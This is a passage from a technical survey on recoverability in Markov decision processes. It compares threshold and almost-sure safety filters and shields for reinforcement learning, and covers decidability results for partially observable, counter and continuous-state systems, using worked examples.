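The threshold filter fails less obviously, because the risks of permitted actions can add up, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's example. Let p = 0.9, and consider a model with two states, s and t, besides H and a trap:

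| State | Action | Outcomes | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | r | H 0.95, trap 0.05 | 0.95 |
| s | l | t | 0.9025 |
| t | the only one | s 0.95, trap 0.05 | 0.9025 |

The best policy takes r in s, so V(s) = 0.95 and V(t) = 0.95 · 0.95 = 0.9025. Every action passes the test. But a system that always takes l in s goes back and forth between s and t, and each round trip has a 5 percent chance of ending in the trap. It avoids the trap for n round trips with probability 0.95ⁿ, which tends to zero, so it eventually enters it with probability one, after 20 round trips on average.

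Trying every action does not help here. If the system takes r with probability q on each visit to s, its return probability x satisfies

x = 0.95q + 0.95(1 − q)x.

For q = 0.5 this gives about 0.905, just above the threshold. For q = 0.1 it gives 0.66, and for q = 0.01 it gives 0.16.

The model also fails the first test, because r has Q = 0.95 but can lead to the trap, where V = 0. Raising p to 0.95 would block l, but the same problem can occur for any p below 1. If we replace 0.95 in the example with the square root of p, every action has Q of at least p, and the loop still ends in the trap.

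This happens because each test starts afresh from the current state, so when the system is back in s, Q no longer includes the risk it ran in t. Measured from the start, the probability of returning is 0.9025 for one round trip followed by r, and 0.857 for two round trips followed by r. A filter that guarantees 0.9 from the start can therefore permit l once but not twice, and it has to record whether the system has already used l.

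### Choosing a set of actions in advance

One remedy is to fix a set of permitted actions for each state and check that even the worst policy using only those actions meets the threshold. In the example, such a set cannot include l if it depends only on the current state, because the system could then take l forever.

Dräger and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, call such a choice of sets a multi-strategy. They assign a penalty to each blocked action and look for the multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty that still meets the requirement. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, whether the penalty for blocking an action is independent of how often the system would encounter that action ("static" penalties) or depends on it ("dynamic" penalties).

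A small example shows why the choice is difficult. A machine goes to one of three rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action that leads to H and a useful but risky one that may lead to a trap:

| Room | Trap probability of the risky action | Penalty for blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 5 |

With p = 0.9, the average trap probability over the three rooms must be at most 0.1, so the trap probabilities of the permitted risky actions can total at most 0.3. Room 1's risky action offers the most value for its risk, but permitting it leaves too little of the 0.3 to permit another. Blocking it and permitting the other two instead lowers the penalty from 10 to 7. With many rooms, this is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

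Dräger and colleagues show that there may be no best multi-strategy under static penalties if multi-strategies can be randomised, permitting an action only some of the time. The penalty can then approach a limit that no multi-strategy attains. Without randomisation, a best one always exists because there are only finitely many memoryless candidates.

The almost-sure filter needs no such optimisation. Its permitted actions lead only to states with V = 1, so whether it permits one action does not depend on which others it permits.

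### Shields

A shield filters the actions of a reinforcement learning agent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues derived shields from a temporal logic specification. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace any blocked action the agent chooses.

The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the practical differences. Lists are easy to use with learning algorithms that accept a set of forbidden actions. Replacing actions works with any algorithm, but it can slow exploration. The agent may also credit a reward to an action it chose but never carried out, so the learner should link the reward to the replacement action. If the shield never changes, a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges, because the shield and the environment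 together form another MDP.

Classical shields keep the agent out of a set of bad states with certainty. The computation models the environment as an opponent and works backward from the bad states, adding every state from which the opponent can force the agent into the set. In a finite MDP, avoiding the bad states with certainty is equivalent to avoiding them with probability one, because any possible violation happens after finitely many steps and so has positive probability.

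Avoiding traps is not the same as being able to return, as the waiting example showed. But if we declare every state with V < 1 bad, the classical shield becomes the almost-sure filter.

Könighofer and colleagues point out that such strict guarantees are often impossible to achieve. A drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves erratically. Sensors seldom fail, but ignoring their failures is too optimistic, and assuming they always fail is too pessimistic. Probabilistic shields therefore accept some risk.

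The simplest threshold rule permits an action if, under the best continuation, the probability of violating safety is at most an absolute threshold θ, say 0.1. But the agent may by chance reach a state where every action exceeds θ. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) then permits the actions that are close in safety to the safest one available. It measures safety over only the next h steps.

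Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative threshold instead. Let risk(a) be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve after action a. Their shield permits a if

δ · risk(a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in that state,

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. Some action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck. But if an action without risk exists, any δ above zero blocks every action that has some risk.

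A relative shield does not prevent the loop between s and t. Actions r and l have risks of 0.05 and 0.0975, so with δ = 0.5 the shield permits both every time. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the specification with high probability. They suggest a stricter absolute threshold that assumes the worst later choices instead of the best. This would block l in the example, but also the only action in t, because the worst policy from there never returns. They warn that such a shield may leave some states with no permitted action.

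Jansen and colleagues tested the relative shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The shield looked ten steps ahead, and the agent trained for 300 games. In a maze of 9 by 7 squares with one ghost, the agent won 84 percent of its games with the shield and 4 percent without it. With two ghosts in a larger maze, the figures were 40 and 4 percent. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent never won, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. According to Jansen and colleagues, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

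### No threshold shield permits every safe policy

The published version of this work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), notes that probabilistic guarantees have no notion of a maximally permissive policy. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), Heck, Macák and colleagues prove that this problem remains even if the shield remembers the full history.

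In a version of their example, a coin toss sends a machine to a left or a right room. In each room, a careful action leads to H and a reckless one leads to a trap. Suppose a policy is acceptable if it returns to H with probability at least p = 0.5. A policy that is reckless in only one room returns with probability 0.5, so it is acceptable whichever room that is. A shield that blocks no acceptable policy must therefore permit both reckless actions, which means it also permits the policy that is reckless in both rooms and never returns.

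Memory does not help, because the shield observes only what happens in the room the machine enters, while the return probability also depends on what the policy would have done in the other room. Heck and colleagues give such a model, with five states and no loops, for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. When the threshold allows no risk, the classical shield guarantees safety and permits every safe policy.

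They then examine what weaker shields can do. Their "optimistic" shield adds up the risk an agent has taken beyond the unavoidable minimum. If every run ends in H or a trap, we can write this extra risk as

Σ Pr(history up to step k) · (V(sₖ) − Q(sₖ,aₖ)), with the sum over the steps so far.

The shield permits an action as long as the sum stays within V(start) − p. In the loop between s and t, this limit is 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05. The first use of l adds 0.0475 to the sum and a second would add 0.0451, so the shield correctly permits l exactly once. In the example with two rooms, the limit is 0.5. A reckless action adds 0.5 in either room, and each run enters only one room, so the shield permits both reckless actions. The shield never blocks a safe policy, but it does not guarantee that the threshold is met.

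A "pessimistic" shield uses the worst case for every path the agent did not take. It blocks both reckless actions and guarantees that the threshold is met, but it can also block safe policies.

Between these extremes are "saturated" shields, which guarantee the threshold but would lose that guarantee if they permitted any further policy. One such shield permits the reckless action only on the left, and another permits it only on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist and give a method that approaches one gradually. The method starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through a record of past choices and adds each one if even the worst policy under the enlarged shield would still meet the threshold. The order of the record matters because permitting an unimportant choice early can use up risk that would have allowed a later one.

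The method can also run while the agent learns, provided it changes the shield only between episodes. If it changed the shield during an episode, it could permit the reckless action in whichever room the machine entered, in effect permitting it in both rooms.

### Dividing the risk in advance

Other methods assign each state s a return probability x(s) to guarantee, where x is 0 in traps and at most 1 in H. They permit an action in s only if the expected value of x after the action is at least x(s). The expected value of x then never falls, whichever permitted actions the system takes. If every run ends in H or a trap, the return probability from s is therefore at least x(s).

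In the loop, permitting l requires x(t) ≥ x(s), and permitting the only action in t requires 0.95 · x(s) ≥ x(t). A fixed table of promises can therefore permit l only if the promised value in s is zero, that is, x(s) = 0.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) applies the same idea to the probability of entering an unsafe state. The method starts from a safe policy and spreads its unused risk over the expected length of a run. If the policy has a risk of 0.04, the limit is 0.1 and a run takes 10 steps on average, a new policy may add 0.006 of risk per step. Any policy that respects this allowance stays within the limit. The proof assumes that every run ends and that the learner's value estimates are exact.

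*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to the state and constrains the agent's actions in this larger model. The best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that meet the threshold, and the safety guarantee holds throughout learning. The method requires a finite MDP and knowledge of the transitions that affect safety. In the two-room example, the enlarged state could record how much risk is allowed in each room, so the agent has to divide the total risk between them before the coin toss.

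### How much the shields permit in practice

Heck and colleagues compared their shields with older ones in four simulated tasks. The tasks were a corridor with slippery floors and a pit, a power management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out, and two drone deliveries, on grids of 13 by 8 and 21 by 15 squares. In each task, they tested an agent that ignores safety, one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acts at random. They tested each agent with three different limits on the probability of reaching a bad state.

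The table shows the results for the agent that ignores safety, with a limit of 0.2. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

| Shield | Corridor | Power management | Small drone grid | Large drone grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Classical | 0; 2% | 0; 77% | 0; 21% | 0; 16% |
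| Relative, by difference | 0.125; 74% | 0.479; 100% | 0.240; 100% | 0.139; 92% |
| Built from a record | 0.125; 97% | 0.097; 91% | 0.200; 66% | 0.200; 74% |
| Built during learning | 0.125; 94% | 0.062; 87% | 0.160; 54% | 0.197; 73% |
| Memoryless | 0.125; 74% | 0.155; 92% | 0.054; 24% | 0; 16% |

The relative shield in this comparison limits the difference in risk between an action and the safest one, instead of the ratio. It exceeded the limit in two of the four tasks, where it blocked nothing. On the large drone grid, it stayed within the limit and permitted more than any shield with a guarantee, but its design did not ensure that result.

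The classical shield kept the risk at zero in every task. In the corridor, it blocked 98 percent of the agent's choices, even though the agent already met the limit of 0.2 there without a shield. The shield built from a record permitted nearly all of the agent's choices.

Memory mattered most in the drone tasks. On the small grid, the shield built from a record permitted 66 percent of the choices, while the memoryless shield permitted 24 percent. For the agent that acts at random on that grid, the memoryless shield permitted more choices, 81 percent compared with 72 percent for the shield built from a record, which permitted no more than the classical shield. A random agent seldom repeats a long history, so permissions tied to particular histories probably help it little.

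The safe shields were fast enough to use during training, handling at least 700 queries per second with less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. The shield built from a record usually came close to its final permissiveness within 40,000 steps. The shares in the table measure how often a shield interferes, but an agent may perform well even if the shield blocks many of its first choices.

### Tiny probabilities and wrong probabilities

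Suppose each attempt to grip the cup also has a one-in-a-billion chance of knocking it to the floor. V at the edge falls from 1 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.000000001), a drop of about 1.25 billionths. This is unlikely to change the result of a threshold test, but the edge is no longer almost-surely recoverable, and the almost-sure filter now blocks both gripping and sweeping.

V sometimes changes more. In the slow repair state D, each try succeeds with probability one in a million. If each try also has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the machine for good, V falls from 1 to about 0.999, because repair takes about a million tries on average. In general, adding an outcome of probability ε to an action lowers V by at most ε times the average number of times the best policy used that action before the change.

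A tiny probability of leaving a trap can have a much larger effect. If the broken machine in X has a one-in-a-billion chance per step of starting to work again, V(X) rises from 0 to 1. All four actions in W, including the one that always breaks the machine, are then almost-surely recoverable, and the threshold filter also permits them all.

A deadline prevents such jumps. The machine's probability of recovering from X within a million steps is only about 0.001. More generally, changing an action's outcomes by a total probability of ε changes the chance of return within h steps by at most h · ε.

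Könighofer and colleagues give another reason for deadlines. A recurring risk eventually causes an accident, so an unlimited horizon makes a probabilistic shield almost as strict as a classical one. They suggest setting the horizon to the length of a mission or the expected life of a battery. Repeated risks can still add up before the deadline. In their example, an agent has a safe action and one that leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 0.1. The agent may take the risky action once, but a shield that checks each step separately and ignores the past would permit it four times, for a total risk of about 0.34.

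A small error in the probabilities can change the threshold verdicts. In the example with s and t, suppose the true success rate of both r and the action in t is 0.94 instead of 0.95. V(t) falls to 0.8836, so with p = 0.9 the filter should block l and the action in t. The almost-sure and positive verdicts stay the same because the transition graph has not changed.

This advantage also applies when the probabilities are uncertain, as long as we know which outcomes are possible. In *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) study models in which an opponent picks the probabilities from a given set at every step. In their example, an action has two outcomes with probabilities close to one half, which the opponent can shift but not reduce to zero. For common kinds of uncertainty, they can determine in polynomial time whether some policy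 returns with probability one whatever the opponent does.

The result can fail if a probability has no positive lower bound. Sproston (2018), in *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains*, considers a transition to the target whose probability may be any number strictly between 0 and 1. The system reaches the target with probability one if that number is fixed, but with probability only about 0.71 if it starts at 1/2 and halves after each attempt, by the same calculation as for the robot that grips less and less often. A gripper that wears out could behave in this way. The journal version, which has the same title, adds that an opponent with finite memory cannot prevent the system from returning in this way, because it cannot keep choosing smaller and smaller values.

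### Which outcomes belong in the model

Asadi and colleagues repeat the earlier argument that a suitable threshold is hard to choose. Supporters of thresholds can reply that the almost-sure test still requires such a choice, because someone has to decide which unlikely accidents to include in the model. Including every conceivable accident may cause the filter to block everything, while leaving out those with a probability below one in a billion also sets a threshold.

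Defenders of the almost-sure test reply that users need only an upper bound on an accident's probability to decide that it is unlikely enough to ignore, while computing V to compare it with p requires fairly accurate probabilities for every transition that matters. The almost-sure filter also remains valid over many steps, so its users do not have to track risk or optimise a set of permitted actions.

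A designer can combine the two approaches by removing rare outcomes from the model, with a total probability of at most ε for each action, and then applying the almost-sure filter to the reduced model. Whichever permitted actions the system takes, the probability that a removed outcome occurs within n steps is at most n · ε. If a helicopter has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each step, this method permits flying and limits the risk of a crash during a 1,000-step flight, including the return, to 0.001.

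This does not help if the useful actions carry substantial risks, such as the 5 percent risk of action r. The system then needs a threshold and a shield that accounts for the risk over the whole run. Neither kind of filter protects against an outcome mistakenly left out of the model because, as Könighofer and colleagues stress, a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model of the world.

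## Hidden and infinite state spaces, 1999 to 2026

The results so far mostly assume a finite model in which the system can observe its current state. Without these assumptions, the three notions of recoverability also differ in whether an algorithm can decide them.

### When the system cannot see its state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), several states may produce the same observation, and a policy can use only past observations and actions. V is now the supremum of the return probabilities that such policies can achieve. It depends on the belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the system might be in.

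| Question | Observed states | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Can some policy return with probability above 0? | graph search | the same graph search |
| Can some policy return with probability 1? | polynomial time | exponential time |
| Can some policy return with probability at least p? | polynomial time | undecidable |

*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) gives a short proof of the first row. If the transition graph has a path to H, a policy that picks every action at random follows that path with positive probability, regardless of the observations. If there is no path, no policy can return. The problem is NLOGSPACE-complete, meaning it is exactly as hard as finding a path in a graph.

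To return with probability one, the system has to keep track of which states it could be in. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses a robot in a small maze as an example. Cells 1 to 5 form a corridor from west to east. Passages lead south from cells 1, 3 and 5 through cells 6, 7 and 8 to cells 9, 10 and 11, respectively. H is cell 10, and cells 9 and 11 are traps. The robot sees only the directions in which it can move, so cells 6, 7 and 8 look the same. We assume that it can detect when it reaches H.

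| The robot knows it is in | Action | It then knows it is in |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7 or 8 | south | H, or one of the traps |
| 6, 7 or 8 | north | 1, 3 or 5, and it can tell which |
| 3 | south | 7 |
| 7 | south | H |

A robot that might be in any of the three passages can go north, walk along the corridor to cell 3 and then go south twice. It is certain to return, but it needs memory, because it must first go north and later go south in cells that look the same.

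Whether an action is permitted therefore depends on what the robot knows. If it knows it is in cell 7, going south has Q = 1. If it could equally well be in cell 6, 7 or 8, going south has Q = 1/3, even if it is actually in cell 7.

### Searching over what the system knows

The support of a belief is the set of states the system might be in. Only the support matters for almost-sure return, because a policy that returns with probability one must do so from every state in the support, however unlikely.

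We can adapt the double loop to search over supports. Let C be a set of candidate supports, and let R contain pairs (s, b), where b is a support and s is the true state, which belongs to b. We assume that the system stays in H after reaching it.

```
 1  C := all supports
 2  repeat
 3      R := all pairs (s, b) with b in C and s in both b and H
 4      repeat
 5          for every other pair (s, b) with b in C and s in b:
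 6              if some action keeps the support in C whatever the system
 7                  observes, and can lead from (s, b) to a pair in R,
 8                  add (s, b) to R
 9      until a whole pass adds nothing
10      drop from C every b with a state s for which (s, b) is not in R
11  until a whole round drops nothing
12  return C
```

Lines 6 and 7 are the two conditions of the original double loop. Line 10 is new. It keeps a support only if there is a path to H from every state the system might be in.

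Once the algorithm stops, the policy can choose at random among the actions that keep the support in C. The pair (s, b) then follows a finite Markov chain in which every pair has a path to H, so the system returns with probability one by the block argument. Conversely, if some policy returns with probability one from b, it also does so from every support reachable from b under that policy, and every state in those supports has a path to H. The algorithm therefore never drops b.

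Tracking only the supports and ignoring the true state can give the wrong answer. Suppose a machine part is equally likely to be worn or broken, and the two look the same. Each repair attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 if the part is worn and never succeeds if it is broken. After a failed attempt the support is still {worn, broken}, so in the graph of supports an attempt either reaches H or can be repeated, just as with gripping the cup. But V is only 0.5, because the part is increasingly likely to be broken as failures accumulate, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 1/4 to 1/6, 1/10 and so on.

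Chatterjee and colleagues use an example of this shape to show that supports alone are not enough to decide a related question, whether a system can stay safe forever with positive probability. Junges and colleagues define almost-sure return by the probabilities in the POMDP, but then treat it as equivalent to almost-sure return in the graph of supports. Testing for return in that graph would wrongly accept the broken part. Their main algorithm avoids the error because it requires a path to H from each possible state.

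### Why almost-sure return takes exponential time

If n states look the same, there can be 2ⁿ − 1 supports, or about a trillion for n = 40. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case. Unlike the NP-hardness results in earlier sections, this lower bound does not depend on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP. Their proof turns a computation with limited memory into a POMDP in which almost-sure return is possible exactly when the computation accepts its input.

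The policy may need exponential memory. Chatterjee and colleagues show this first for avoiding a bad state. In their example, a robot starts on one of several circular tracks whose lengths are different prime numbers, and it cannot tell which track it is on. At every stop it has an even chance of going back to the start, which it notices, and otherwise it moves on. A special "exit" action is safe only at the last stop of a track, and each track forbids one of the ordinary actions at that stop.

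With tracks of 2, 3, 5 and 7 stops, the robot always has a safe ordinary action until step 210, when it would be at the last stop whichever track it was on. It then has to exit, so it must be able to count to 210. With the first ten primes as track lengths, there are 129 stops in total, but the robot must count to 6,469,693,230. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that almost-sure return can also require exponential memory.

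### Shields for hidden states

A shield for almost-sure return permits an action only if every support that can follow lies in C. In the maze, it lets the robot go south from cell 7 only when the current support excludes cells 6 and 8. As in the observed case, the system returns with probability one if it keeps choosing at random among the permitted actions.

Junges and colleagues compute such shields in two ways. One represents the supports by decision diagrams, but in their experiments this generally failed to prevent the exponential growth. The other looks for simple policies with a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment satisfying a logical formula. This second method builds on *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015), which showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a policy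 using only the current observation is enough.

In the maze, no such policy works for a robot that knows it is in cell 6 or 8, but one works from cells 1 and 5. Junges and colleagues' program finds that policy first and adds it to the model as a shortcut. In the next round, "go north, then take the shortcut" works for the robot in cell 6 or 8. The program can handle models with billions of supports, but it may miss some from which return is possible. If it does, a shield based on its result is stricter than necessary but still safe. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the same kind of computation to shield a planner that chooses its actions while it runs.

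Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide a large model into smaller ones. In one example, a robot moves on a grid with five traps and sometimes slips, moving two squares instead of one. The robot can tell only whether it is in a trap, at the target or elsewhere. Carr and colleagues split the grid into quadrants and compute a shield for each. Every quadrant's model also includes the squares just across its border, so the shield accounts for moves that leave the quadrant, and the robot's knowledge carries over when it crosses. They report that agents stayed safe in environments about a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle.

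All these shields need to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are.

### Why the threshold question is undecidable

The almost-sure test works because a finite model has only finitely many supports. The threshold test depends on the probabilities in the belief, which can take infinitely many values. Sequences of actions can encode arbitrarily long strings in these values, which makes the problem undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every model.

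Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, gives a short proof for systems that observe nothing, so a policy is just a list of actions. The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle that no algorithm can always solve. We are given pairs of strings, such as

| Pair | Upper string | Lower string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 011 | 11 |

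and have to choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the upper and lower strings join up to the same text. Here the sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 works, because both rows read 101110011.

To turn the puzzle into a POMDP, let each action stand for one pair:

1. Build a machine that reads binary digits. At each digit, it stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise reads on. If it stops, it succeeds on a 1 and fails on a 0. Its chance of success is then the value of the string as a binary fraction. For 101, it is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625.
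2. At the start, choose secretly and with equal probability whether the machine reads the upper or the lower strings. If it reads the lower ones, swap success and failure. If the two texts have values x and y, the chance of success is A = x/2 + (1 − y)/2. This equals 1/2 exactly when x = y.
3. Run two independent copies, and let the system return to H if the first succeeds and the second fails. The return probability is A(1 − A), which is at most 1/4 and reaches 1/4 only when A = 1/2.

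Some policy therefore returns with probability at least 1/4 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (Strings that differ only in trailing zeros have the same value, but a small change to the coding excludes this case.) No algorithm can answer the threshold question, because it would also decide whether the puzzle has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) brought undecidability results to automated planning in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*. Rote, in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, attributes the first proof of the underlying theorem to Nasu and Honda in 1969, although later authors often credit Paz. Rote shows that the emptiness problem remains undecidable for a single fixed automaton with seven states, where only the starting probabilities vary.

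Allowing approximate answers does not make the problem decidable. Even if we know that either some sequence of actions succeeds with probability at least 0.99 or every sequence succeeds with probability at most 0.01, no algorithm can always tell which is the case. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) lists this result, which comes from the 2003 version of Madani and colleagues' work.

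### Probability as close to one as we like

A state is limit-sure if policies can bring its return probability as close to 1 as we like, even if none attains 1.

In a finite MDP with observed states, limit-sure and almost-sure return are the same, because some memoryless policy attains V.

With hidden states, they can differ. Fijalkow describes an example by Gimbert and Oualhadj, which we can picture as a robot in the dark. It has two actions:

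| The robot is | Step forward | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| at the start | left or right room, 0.5 each | stays |
| in the left room | H | stays 0.6, start 0.4 |
| in the right room | trap | stays 0.4, start 0.6 |

The robot never knows where it is. Suppose it repeatedly steps forward and then waits n times. If it is still in a room after n waits, it is 1.5ⁿ times as likely to be in the left room as in the right one. Otherwise it is back at the start, and the next step forward begins a new round. If it continues for long enough, its return probability approaches

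0.6ⁿ / (0.6ⁿ + 0.4ⁿ).

This is about 0.983 for n = 10 and 0.9997 for n = 20, so V = 1. But the robot can reach H only by stepping forward when it might be in the right room, so no policy returns with probability one. A larger n also takes more rounds, on average about 325 for n = 10 and about 55,000 for n = 20.

If we change both 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5, the robot learns nothing by waiting and V falls to 0.5, even though the transition graph is the same. So with hidden states, whether V equals 1 depends on the transition probabilities, although whether a policy can attain 1 does not. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that it is undecidable whether V = 1.

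Restricting the policies or the models can make the problem easier. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) determines the problem's complexity for policies with little memory. But *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) notes that the problem remains undecidable if a policy may use any finite amount of memory. The paper studies models that reveal their exact state from time to time, and gives an exponential-time method for computing the highest probability of reaching a given set of beliefs.

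The gap can also appear in finite, fully observed models if we change what counts as success. In *The Complexity of Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes*, Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi study how to bring all members of a large population into a target state at the same moment. In their example, half of the inactive cells become active at each step. A controller can hold active cells back and then release them, and each released cell glows for one step. If the controller waits n steps, a share of 1 − 1/2ⁿ of the cells glows at once, which can be as close to 1 as we like but never equals 1.

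### A random walk that drifts away

With infinitely many states, the notions can differ even when the state is fully observed and there are no actions to choose between. An example is a walk on the heights 0, 1, 2, … that moves up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4, where H is height 0. Every height has a path to H, so every height is positively recoverable.

Let r be the probability of ever getting one level lower. The walk either moves down immediately or moves up and then has to come down two levels, so

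r = 0.4 + 0.6r².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. As in the finite case, the return probability is the smallest solution, so r = 2/3. To return from height n, the walk has to get one level lower n times, so

V(n) = (2/3)ⁿ.

The recovery probability is about 0.13 at height 5, 0.017 at height 10 and one in a million at height 34. With p = 0.1, heights 1 to 5 are p-recoverable and higher ones are not. No height above 0 is almost surely recoverable.

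In a finite chain, a path to H from every state guarantees return with probability one. This guarantee fails for the walk, even though no transition has a probability below 0.4, because the proof needs blocks of a fixed length in which the chain can always reach H, and the walk can be arbitrarily far from H. The walk is still consistent with the zero-one law, which applies only when the return probability stays above some fixed positive number.

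In an infinite state space, unlike a finite one, the transition graph alone does not determine whether recovery is almost sure. If a walk moves down one step with probability d and up one step otherwise, its probability r of ever reaching the next level down satisfies r = d + (1 − d)r² and equals the smaller of the solutions, 1 and d/(1 − d). The probability of returning to 0 from height n is V(n) = rⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows if d is below 0.5 and is 1 at every height if d is at least 0.5. The average return time from height n is 5n steps for d = 0.6 but infinite for d = 0.5, even though return has probability one in both cases.

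### Counter systems

The height in the random walk is a counter. More general counter systems have finitely many control states and several counters that hold non-negative integers. A transition can raise or lower the counters, but is unavailable if it would take one below zero. In *Qualitative Analysis of VASS-Induced MDPs*, Abdulla, Ciobanu and colleagues (2016) study such systems when a controller makes some of the moves and chance makes the others. The controller aims to reach a given control state.

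In one example, success is limit-sure but not almost-sure, although the controller sees everything. We can picture it as a machine whose controller first loads any finite number of fuses and then tries to start it. Each attempt uses one fuse and succeeds with probability 1/2, so with n fuses the machine starts with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Loading more fuses brings this probability arbitrarily close to 1, but the controller has to stop loading at some point, and the fuses might then run out before the machine starts.

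For a chance of return above zero, the probabilities do not matter, and Abdulla and colleagues note that the question reduces to one about ordinary counter systems without chance. For the stronger notions, the answer depends on who can change the counters:

| Who changes the counters | Certain return | Almost-sure return | Limit-sure return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller and chance | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
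| Chance only | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Chance only, and a move is always available | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Controller only | decidable | decidable | decidable |

The proof for the first row uses the fact that a program with two counters can carry out any computation if it can test whether a counter is zero. The counter system has no such test, so the controller has to declare that a counter is zero. A random step then either continues the computation or lowers that counter and enters a trap. If the counter really is zero, it can't be lowered, so the computation continues safely. If it isn't zero, the controller ends in the trap with probability 1/2.

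If the program reaches its final state, a controller that reports truthfully reaches H with certainty. If the program never does, the controller must misreport at least once to reach H, so V is at most 1/2. An algorithm for almost-sure or limit-sure return would therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which is impossible.

When only the controller can change the counters, a higher counter value never hurts the controller. For limit-sure return, Abdulla and colleagues look for loops that raise a counter. The controller can repeat such a loop until the counter is as high as needed, so their algorithm can then ignore that counter. Removing one counter at a time eventually leaves a finite MDP, where limit-sure and almost-sure return coincide.

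Piribauer and Baier (2024), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, consider systems with a single counter that finish when the counter drops below zero. An earlier algorithm decides in polynomial time whether some policy finishes with probability one, but nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide the threshold question of whether the highest probability of finishing exceeds a given p. Piribauer and Baier prove that such an algorithm would also solve the Positivity problem, which has been open for decades. That problem is to decide whether a sequence such as the Fibonacci numbers, where each term is a fixed combination of earlier ones, ever becomes negative. Unlike in POMDPs, though, algorithms can approximate the highest probability.

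### Certificates for continuous states

A robot's position can take any value in a range, so we cannot list its states and rank each one, as the certificates for finite models do. We can instead look for a function f that assigns a non-negative number to every state and tends to fall as the system runs. The value of f is a supermartingale if its expected next value is never higher than its current value.

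Under a given policy, the system returns to H almost surely if the expected value of f falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step outside H. Since f cannot become negative, the system takes at most f(s)/ε steps on average to return from state s, so it returns with probability one.

Suppose a robot is at distance x from its base, and H contains all distances up to 1. At each step, its distance halves with probability 0.8 and doubles with probability 0.2. With f(x) = x, the expected next value is

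0.8 · x/2 + 0.2 · 2x = 0.8x.

Outside H, this is a fall of at least 0.2, so a robot at distance 5 returns with probability one, after at most 25 steps on average. The same short calculation covers infinitely many states. Because the condition also bounds the average return time, it cannot hold for the random walk with d = 0.5, whose average return time is infinite.

A threshold certificate allows for failure. Suppose the robot is lost for good at a distance of 100 or more. In general, let f be at least M in every forbidden state, and let it fall by at least ε on average at every step before the system reaches H or a forbidden state. The system then reaches one or the other with probability one, and the expected value of f at that moment is at most f(s). The probability of ending in a forbidden state is therefore at most f(s)/M, which gives

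return probability ≥ 1 − f(s)/M.

For the robot at distance 5, this lower bound is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95, while the true probability is about 0.999. The function x² gives a tighter bound. Its expected next value is 0.8 · x²/4 + 0.2 · 4x² = x², so it does not rise, and the probability of getting lost is at most 25/10,000. We already know from f(x) = x that the robot cannot wander forever, so it returns with probability at least 0.9975.

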